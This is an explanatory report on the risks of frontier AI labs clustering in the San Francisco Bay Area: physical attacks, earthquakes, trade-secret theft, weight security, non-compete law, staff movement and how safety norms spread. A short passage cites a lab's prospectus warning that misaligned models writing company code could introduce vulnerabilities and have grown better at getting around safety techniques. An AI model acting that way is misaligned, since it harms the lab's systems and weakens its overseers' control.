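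The most serious confirmed attack came on April 10, 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, authorities said, he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down (Newsday, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Authorities said he had traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman and had written about AI's danger to humanity (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

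Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney brought separate charges, including attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to those two charges in May. Neither case appears to have reached a verdict by early December.

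Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over possible gunfire near Altman's home. This should not count as a second attack, because the two were charged with negligent discharge and OpenAI told Fox News that the incident had nothing to do with Altman.

Moreno-Gama allegedly came from Texas, so moving OpenAI to another American city would not have stopped him from getting there. The short distance between Altman's home and OpenAI's office may have helped Moreno-Gama get to both within an hour, but chief executives in any city often live near work. Clustering makes more difference to people who are angry at the whole industry, because they can find several labs in one place.

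Clustering helps peaceful protesters just as much, and they are far more common than attackers. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices, while others did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Members of Stop AI have also blocked OpenAI's doors, which is illegal but not violent. In December, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, according to Fortune (2026). Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent and that it removed Reichstadter and another co-founder in 2025. The other co-founder disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

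After the firebombing, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). But many people who reject violence, including some who run the labs, also believe AI could endanger humanity. Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If officials treated that belief as a warning sign of violence, they would cast suspicion on many of the safety researchers whose criticism helps them oversee the labs.

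### A Bay Area earthquake

The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that studies earthquakes, estimates a 72% chance that at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more will strike the Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. If *r* is the average number of such earthquakes per year and the risk is constant, then

1 − e^(−30r) = 0.72

which gives an *r* of about 0.042. That is roughly a 4% chance in any one year, or 19% over five years. The USGS forecast is more complicated, because the risk on each fault depends partly on how long ago it last broke, but the simpler sum gives a reasonable idea of the scale.

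An earthquake of that size would not necessarily close the labs. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, of magnitude 6.9, began about 60 miles south of San Francisco. It killed 63 people and closed the Bay Bridge for a month, but most of the city's office buildings survived. A closer earthquake could do much more harm. In a USGS scenario for a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault, across the bay from San Francisco, about 800 people die and parts of the East Bay lack running water for weeks or months. OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay stand on filled land, which can behave like a liquid when shaken. Modern buildings there rest on deep piles, so the streets and pipes around them are probably in more danger than the offices.

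Most of the labs' computers are in other states, so an earthquake would be unlikely to destroy a frontier model or stop customers from using it. The labs would mainly lose people and their work. Some employees could die, and many others might be without power, caring for relatives or living somewhere else. Companies can restore code from a backup, but not knowledge that only a few engineers have. About half of Anthropic's staff work outside the region, so it could probably continue at a reduced pace.

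Meanwhile, the models would keep running with fewer people watching them. If a model caused a serious incident in the days after the earthquake, the lab would usually have to report it to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, which would be busy with the earthquake. SB 53 does not require labs to show that staff in another region could monitor their models or shut them down. California's November report recommends verified shutdown plans for AI companies, and such plans could cover this case.

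To isolate the effect of clustering, suppose four labs each have a 4% chance per year of a disabling earthquake. The labs are either all in one region, where any such earthquake disables all four, or in four regions with independent risks.

| | One region | Four regions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an earthquake disables at least one lab in a given year | 4% | 15% |
| Chance that earthquakes disable all four in the same year | 4% | About 1 in 400,000 |
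| Average number of labs disabled per year | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Spreading the labs out would make it more likely that at least one of them was disrupted in a given year, but it would almost eliminate the chance of all four being disrupted at once. The average loss would stay the same unless some of the labs moved to safer places. New York and Texas have much less earthquake risk than the Bay Area, but Seattle has had damaging earthquakes too.

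### The theft at Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets from a Bay Area company was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets concerned the chips, networking equipment and software that let Google combine thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training large models, but did not include model weights.

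While he worked at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023, he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China match international standards in computing infrastructure. He downloaded the files to his own computer that December, less than two weeks before he resigned. Authorities arrested him in March 2024.

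At the trial in San Francisco, prosecutors called a computer scientist from MIT to show that Google's technology was secret and extremely valuable. A defense expert said the files would not let anyone replicate the technology and had minimal value to competitors, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

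The espionage convictions stood for less than seven months. Economic espionage, unlike ordinary trade-secret theft, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity tied to one. The evidence of Ding's plans to work with Chinese state entities dated from September 2023 or later, months after he copied the files. But prosecutors argued that he conceived the plan as early as May 2022, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

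Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument on August 20 and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that the evidence merely suggested Ding had later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

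Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

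On October 19, the State Department sanctioned five entities connected to him: Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. It does not require a link to a foreign government, which prosecutors had failed to prove.

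Clustering does not seem to have mattered much to how Ding met his Chinese partners. According to the indictment, he spent about five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there. But clustering may have made his plans look less unusual. His lawyers said he had followed a common path for Silicon Valley entrepreneurs by preparing a start-up while still at a large company, according to The Wire China. They also described the files as personal notes. Where many employees plan to leave to start companies, managers may find it harder to notice the few who plan to take secrets with them.

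### Foreign recruitment and unfair suspicion

Intelligence and defense officials have long warned about China's efforts to obtain American technology, as Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) noted. In October 2023, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security services met in Silicon Valley to give that warning publicly. The head of Britain's MI5 said Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the United Kingdom online. Recruiters who work this way can contact an engineer in any city, but Silicon Valley also offers them industry events, shared apartments and friend groups that include staff from several labs, so one contact can lead to others.

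The labs share the officials' concern. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that some of the industry's secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million, and that spies were surely trying to steal them. An employee could memorize such a secret, so checking bags and computers would not stop the theft. Neither the labs nor the government has published figures on how often foreign recruiters succeed.

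China's government has similar worries about its own labs. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information there.

In the United States, these fears are mainly about Chinese-born staff, who make up a large part of the field. The research group MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and 37% in the United States.

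From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found that almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that many cases included no charge of spying or stealing secrets. Prosecutors dropped several cases, including one about the grant forms of Gang Chen, an MIT professor. In a later survey of scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 61% had considered leaving the United States. Researchers who move to China because they fear prosecution take their knowledge there legally.

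The same issue came up in Ding's case. In April 2025, Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the charges if a different country had been involved, as Law360 reported. He still let the case go to trial, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

Screening by origin is also a poor way to find thieves. Suppose a lab investigates 1,000 Chinese-born employees, one of whom is stealing secrets, and its investigators catch 90% of thieves and wrongly accuse 5% of innocent people. They would accuse about 50 innocent people and probably the one thief, so about 98% of the accused would be innocent. The lab would also miss every thief born elsewhere. Limiting and recording all employees' access to secrets avoids both problems because it does not depend on guessing who is disloyal.

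Investigators also have to distinguish thieves from whistleblowers, since both may copy confidential files. A whistleblower may do so to give a regulator documents about a danger, a purpose that California law protects in some cases.

### How secure are the model weights?

Trade secrets can help a rival build a better model, but someone who steals the weights has the finished model and can run it without the lab's safeguards. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each describes the strongest kind of attacker that a lab could usually stop.

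| Level | Attackers the lab could usually stop | Budget RAND assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

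In 2024, RAND thought level 5 was out of reach and that labs would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Its budgets for attackers are now out of date, because AI models can do much of the work that once required skilled hackers. A group with $10,000 can attempt far more than it could in 2024, and it does not need to be near the lab.

The labs have since tightened their security. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without state backing. The protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically targeted the company, so Anthropic did not promise everything in RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels as targets and sets higher ones for models that could automate AI research. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had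 restricted which employees could see sensitive projects and added fingerprint checks at some doors. None of the labs appears to have published an outside audit showing that it has reached level 4 or 5.

The federal government has mostly offered to cooperate with the labs on security. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told defense, intelligence and other agencies to help leading developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders. California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of security for model weights.

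By late 2026, the labs' own models had become a security concern too. Anthropic said in its prospectus, according to Nolan, that its models write a large and growing share of its code and that misaligned behavior could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". The company also warned that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques. Background checks on staff don't address this risk, which would be the same in any city.

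### One well-protected region or many sites?

Clustering also helps security. The FBI's San Francisco office covers all four Bay Area labs, and its agents can get to know the labs' security teams. Three days after the attack on Altman's home, the head of that office appeared at a news conference with the city's police chief and district attorney. Federal prosecutors in the region also have long experience with technology crimes. In 2000, they set up the country's first unit for computer hacking and intellectual property crimes, and they had prosecuted an Apple engineer for stealing self-driving car secrets before they charged Ding.

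This experience may deter some thieves, but it did not help Google catch Ding early. Google discovered his copying more than a year and a half after it began, although the FBI had an office nearby. The prosecutors then lost half of their case over the question of his intent.

Labs can also warn one another about threats without being close together. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and attacks. The members include Amazon and Microsoft, which are based in the Seattle area. Security chiefs who meet regularly may trust each other more and share warnings sooner, but a written agreement can include companies from any region.

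Spreading the labs out would make it less likely that one earthquake disrupted all of them, but it would create more places to protect. Each research site needs guards, secure rooms and reliable staff, and the connections between sites give hackers more opportunities. High security is more expensive with more sites, because every site with access to the model weights has to meet the same standard. RAND recommended keeping the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Protection against earthquakes calls for copies in several regions, so a lab has to balance the risk of theft against the risk of earthquake damage.

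A new location can bring new dangers. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI had also planned a site. Isolation also does not stop insiders from leaking secrets. During World War II, the United States built its atomic weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, a remote site in New Mexico, and controlled who could enter. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked there, still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

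A lab could prepare for an earthquake without dispersing its researchers by training a small team in another region to monitor its models and shut them down if the San Francisco office stopped responding. The team would need privileged access, which would add some insider risk, but far less than opening several full research sites would. OpenAI and Anthropic could each base such a team in their New York or London offices.

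## How do staff and technical knowledge move between labs?

A researcher who resigns from OpenAI on Friday can start work across town at Anthropic on Monday. California law stops employers from banning such moves. The researcher may not take files or reveal secrets, but they still remember what they learned.

### California's ban on non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a time after leaving. *Section 16600* of the California Business and Professions Code (2024) voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession". The rule dates from 1872. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to make an exception for narrow clauses in employment contracts. The main exceptions in the code are for people who sell or leave a business they own. A lab that buys a start-up can therefore bind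 the founders who sell it their shares, but not the engineers it hires afterward.

California strengthened its ban on non-competes in 2023. One law wrote the *Edwards* ruling into statute, according to At the Lectern's *Legislature codifies Supreme Court opinion on noncompete agreements* (2023). Another, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), voids non-competes regardless of where and when the employee signed them. Courts in other states do not always accept California's rule. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order enforcing a Massachusetts non-compete against a former manager at the betting company DraftKings who had left for a rival's Los Angeles office.

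Employers who put a void clause in a contract risk civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Since January 2026, California has also restricted "stay-or-pay" terms, which make people pay their employer if they leave. Under certain conditions, a lab can still recover part of a signing bonus from someone who leaves within two years.

The United States has no national ban on non-compete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission adopted one in 2024, but a judge in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. New York, where OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, still allows reasonable non-competes. Massachusetts, where Anthropic has a smaller office, usually limits them to a year.

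### What still binds someone who leaves

Trade-secret law applies everywhere in the United States. A company can sue a former employee who takes or uses valuable information that it has tried to keep secret. Deliberate theft is also a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison per count, according to the US Department of Justice (2026). Most labs also make employees sign confidentiality agreements that still bind them after they leave.

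Unvested shares, which an employee receives only by staying, discourage researchers from changing labs. For example, a researcher granted $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years would forfeit $2.5 million by leaving after 18 months. A rival lab can offset that loss by offering $2.5 million of its own shares. Competition for staff has also weakened this incentive to stay. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait six months before any of their shares vested.

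### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian asked why Silicon Valley had overtaken the technology companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston. Between 1975 and 1990, Silicon Valley added about 150,000 technology jobs, three times as many as Route 128. From interviews and company histories, Saxenian concluded that Silicon Valley's engineers changed jobs often and shared ideas across companies, while large Boston firms such as Digital Equipment kept their staff and knowledge to themselves. She compared only two regions, chosen after one had pulled ahead. The regions also made different products. Boston relied heavily on minicomputers, which lost their market to personal computers, so it might have declined even if its engineers had changed jobs more often.

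In a 1999 article in the New York University Law Review, the legal scholar Ronald Gilson accepted much of Saxenian's account but thought the cause was law more than culture. Massachusetts courts enforced non-competes and California's did not. No company would want to give up non-competes alone, because it would lose its secrets while its rivals kept theirs. California's rule applied to every company there, so each lost some knowledge and gained some from the others. Gilson's explanation fits the history, but he did not measure how often people changed jobs.

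*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), by Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer, measured how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers from 1994 to 2001. It used the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey that asks people whether they still work for the same employer. On average, 1.95% of the men changed employers each month. Living in Silicon Valley raised that rate by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the average. If these rates held for a year, about 21% of workers would change employers at the average rate and 28% at the higher one.

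Computer workers elsewhere in California changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which supports Gilson's view that state law matters. But Californians in other industries did not change jobs more often than people in other states, although the same law covered them. California's ban on non-competes therefore seems to raise mobility only where employers already want to hire from one another. The study did not record who had signed a non-compete, and it left out women. Its survey also follows addresses rather than people, so it loses anyone who moves house for a new job.

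Later research compared the same place before and after a change in the law. Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patent records to show that job changes among Michigan inventors then fell by about 8% relative to other states that did not enforce non-competes. This is better evidence that the law itself matters, though the effect is much smaller than Silicon Valley's 40%. None of these studies covers frontier AI labs, where pay is far higher and there are fewer employers to choose from.

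### London's year-long waits

English courts enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and six months for others, and paid them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had become a Microsoft vice president, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair about how to escape their non-competes. Google said it used them selectively.

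A year-long noncompete clause can make a researcher's knowledge much less useful to a rival, because some of it becomes outdated or public. But Google can't impose one on the DeepMind researchers it employs in California. In Britain, a noncompete may also lead people to leave research for a year without stopping a rival from recruiting them. The British government published options for reform in November 2025, including a ban and a three-month limit, but had apparently not changed the law by early December 2026.

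### How often do lab staff leave?

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. In May 2025, it estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It gave no comparable figure for xAI. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

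An investor estimated these figures from researchers' profiles, not the labs' own records, and some researchers update their profiles late or don't have one. The two-year figures also cover only people who joined by 2023, when Anthropic was very small, so they may not hold for the thousands it has hired since. The ratios may partly reflect company size. If OpenAI had twice as many engineers as Anthropic and everyone was equally likely to switch, twice as many people would move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. But that difference in size would not explain a ratio of eight to one.

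The evidence from 2026 is less systematic. All 11 people who founded xAI with Elon Musk had left by June, according to The Next Web (2026). Founders are a small and unusual group, so this does not show how many ordinary engineers left. In a lawsuit filed in July, Apple said that more than 400 of its former employees worked at OpenAI. A better-known case arose from eight departures from xAI. Apple gave no starting date for its count, so it can't be used to calculate a yearly rate.

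### Meta's hiring campaign

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new lab. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then told staff about 11 other recruits, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. They had helped build GPT-4o, OpenAI's first reasoning models and Google's Gemini, so Meta gained experience from several competing projects in a few weeks.

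OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. Bloomberg reported that Meta offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on AI models, more than $200 million over several years.

Meta's recruiting campaign did not depend on its location, as three of the recruits had set up OpenAI's office in Zurich. Wired reported that at least two researchers returned to OpenAI within weeks, so money did not always keep people at Meta. Even short stays can spread knowledge, because researchers who return have seen how the other lab works.

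### Companies founded by former staff

Leavers also take their knowledge into new companies. OpenAI and DeepMind have produced the most:

| Company | Founded | Founders' earlier employers | Main office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | San Francisco |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Google, Microsoft | Bay Area |
| Mistral | 2023 | Google DeepMind, Meta | Paris |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Mainly OpenAI | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv |
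| Reflection AI | 2024 | Google DeepMind | New York |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mainly OpenAI | San Francisco |
| AMI Labs | 2025 | Meta | Paris |

Mistral's founders had worked in the Paris research offices of Google and Meta, so an American lab's foreign branch can help start a competitor abroad. People also return to the large labs. Two of Thinking Machines' founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026, and another had already joined Meta.

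Sometimes a larger company hires most of a start-up's staff at once. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection, a Californian lab, and most of its staff. It paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a license to use its models. The license also reduced the risk of a lawsuit over what those employees knew.

### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first engineers. OpenAI offered him a job in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI sued him on August 28. The company claimed that he had sold about $7 million in shares, resigned three days later, and then admitted in writing that he had stolen secrets and tried to hide it. It also alleged that he had copied its entire source code to a personal cloud account.

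On September 2, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another xAI competitor, and from discussing generative AI with OpenAI's staff. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) also required him to give up access to his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could search them. The work restriction resembled a non-compete, but it was to end once xAI confirmed that its confidential files were gone, so it protected the files without permanently keeping Li from using his skills at a rival.

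Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer accepted there would be an order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. No criminal charge against him appears to have become public by early December 2026.

xAI sued OpenAI as well in September 2025, claiming that it had recruited eight people as part of a plan to get xAI's secrets. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) said that Li had never worked there or sent it any code, and that it makes new employees promise not to bring confidential information. It also pointed out that xAI's own founders had come from competing labs.

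Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). Two of the eight had allegedly copied important files, and both had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter. Lin thought this was not enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged them. She wrote that xAI might have a case against a couple of the employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant.

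In its revised complaint, xAI focused on a presentation that Li gave when he applied to OpenAI. His slides allegedly described how xAI had trained Grok 4, which methods had worked best and what had gone wrong. The first slide carried the words "confidential material". Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dismissed the case again on June 15, this time without letting xAI revise its complaint. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she wrote that employers routinely ask about past work. She found that xAI had not shown that Li displayed the slides, that they were detailed enough to reveal secrets, or that his interviewers would have understood the label as xAI's. Even if they had heard a secret, she concluded, passively receiving it would not break the federal law.

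xAI appealed on July 13, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The same day, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### When does experience become a stolen secret?

An engineer who changes labs may use general skills learned at the old one, such as how to find faults in a training run. The exact settings, data and code behind a particular model can be trade secrets. Some knowledge falls between the two, such as which of ten promising methods failed. An engineer can take that knowledge to a rival lab without copying anything, and it could save the rival months of work.

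Some states let a judge stop a former employee from taking a similar job if the employee would "inevitably" use the old employer's secrets. California rejects that idea because it would create a non-compete that the employee never signed (Tishler, 2026, *XAI V. OpenAI*). California judges therefore look for evidence of what people actually did.

Copied files are the clearest evidence against an employee. JD Supra's *Trade Secret Wars Continue With Tech Companies Battling For Talent* reports that in Apple's dispute with the chip start-up Rivos, a judge let claims continue against engineers who had transferred confidential files shortly before changing jobs. A case against the new employer also needs evidence of what that company did. Lin contrasted xAI's claims with an earlier case in which a company allegedly received a report clearly marked as belonging to the biotechnology firm Genentech,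 with a warning not to show it to others.

Apple's July lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that OpenAI's chief hardware officer told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions at their interviews, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026). That kind of instruction was missing from xAI's case. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. In a separate case in April 2026, a federal judge in California barred an AI data company from using information it had allegedly obtained by interviewing and hiring a competitor's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026).

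A company can also cite a rival's suspiciously fast progress as evidence of theft. In 2019, a judge ruled for the self-driving car company WeRide partly because a competitor had shown advanced abilities only ten weeks after a WeRide employee left. But this argument is harder to make about AI models, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out. All the leading labs improve quickly, and outsiders can't see which training methods they use. Trade-secret law therefore works fairly well against people who copy files but poorly against those who remember what worked.

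### Why rules for a single lab leak

Suppose a government finds a training technique so dangerous that it orders one lab to stop using it. Twenty of the lab's researchers understand the technique. If they leave at the rate SignalFire estimated for OpenAI, each has a 33% chance of leaving within two years. If a quarter of leavers join a rival, each researcher has about an 8% chance of taking the technique to one:

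1 − (1 − 0.33 × 0.25)²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The chance that at least one of them joined a rival within two years would be 82%, or 64% at Anthropic's estimated rate. The true chance is hard to calculate because the one-in-four share is a guess and colleagues often leave together. The order could also increase departures by giving researchers who wanted to continue the work a new reason to move.

A former employee can't rebuild a frontier model from memory, because the new lab would also need computers, data and other skilled people, but the leading labs already have these. Secrets only a few lines long, like those Anthropic's Dario Amodei described, are the easiest to take. Departing staff do much less to undermine an order that restricts a particular finished model, because nobody can memorize its weights.

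Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with Delaware and California, its safety committee can halt an OpenAI release, but it has no power over a former employee who builds a similar model at Meta or at a new company. General laws such as SB 53 are better suited to these moves because they apply to every developer above their thresholds. But SB 53's revenue threshold could exempt Safe Superintelligence from most duties, because its founders set it up to do research without selling products.

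The labs' concentration helps California regulate researchers who change jobs. A state rule on research would still cover a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, xAI or Meta's Menlo Park headquarters, but not one who moved to Seattle, London or Beijing. If the four labs were in different states, the rule could stop applying to someone after an ordinary job change.

To ban a technique at every lab, officials would have to tell the labs what it is. A detailed public rule could teach it to developers who had never heard of it. Officials could instead describe the dangerous result, such as a model that can train its own successor, and require every lab to report when it is close to that result. This would reveal less, but inspectors would have to recognize the technique when a lab used it under another name.

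## Do safety norms spread as staff change employers?

A safety norm is a practice that people in the industry expect of one another whether or not a law requires it, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Researchers who change labs can take these expectations with them as easily as training methods. Safety norms have clearly spread between labs, but most of the evidence suggests that published documents, government deadlines and shared alarm caused this. There is less evidence that job changes within the Bay Area contributed.

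### How a norm could spread

The simplest way for a safety norm to spread is for someone who learned it at one lab to introduce it at the next. The best example involves a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, where Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes worked together after leaving OpenAI. Its testing team later became METR. Christiano and Barnes helped develop the idea that a lab should decide in advance which safeguards a model needs at each level of ability. Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI, published the first such policy in September 2023 and thanked the Berkeley team for its help.

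Competition for recruits can also spread a norm, even if nobody brings it from a rival. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this part of a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei runs Anthropic and gives no names or numbers, so this is weak evidence of how often it works. But the incentive is plausible, and it should be stronger in a cluster, where recruits can choose between several labs without moving.

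Friends at different labs also compare practices, mostly in private. One public example came in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without publishing its safety tests. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticized the omission online, and Marks called it reckless. xAI published a safety report on the model about six weeks later, but the criticism may not have been the reason, because xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the European code of practice.

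### The same moves can weaken safety

Staff can also carry urgency and secrecy between labs. Someone who has seen a rival's progress may persuade a new employer to hurry, and a recruit used to strict secrecy may share less with outside researchers.

When concerned employees leave, they also weaken the group that might have restrained their old lab. The economist Albert Hirschman analyzed this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organization can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Hirschman pointed out that those who care most about quality often leave first. For example, if the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to press for improvement. However, voice carries more weight if managers believe people might leave, and loyalty keeps some people in place long enough to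 argue.

Suppose two labs have 100 researchers each, and 30 at the first and 50 at the second would object to a rushed release. If 10 of the objectors at the first lab move to the second, the share of objectors falls from 30% to 22% at the first and rises from 50% to 55% at the second. The move leaves the total number of objectors unchanged but makes the less careful lab even less careful.

Departures from OpenAI may have concentrated safety norms rather than spread them. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. If many safety-minded engineers make the same move, as the career data suggests they might, they bring their standards to a lab that already has similar ones. OpenAI would then improve only if it changed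 its practices to stop losing people.

Employees' threats to quit don't always favor caution. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The board gave in within five days. It had said that Altman was not consistently candid with it, not that he had neglected safety, but the staff still overruled the people responsible for supervising him. The threat did not require a rival lab in the same city, since Microsoft could make a credible job offer from Redmond.

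### Testing the idea on safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the easiest norm to trace because most have a public date. The table gives their early history, before California required them.

| Developer | Main office | First framework | Months after Anthropic | Staff links and outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | September 2023 | – | Founders and some outside advisers came from OpenAI |
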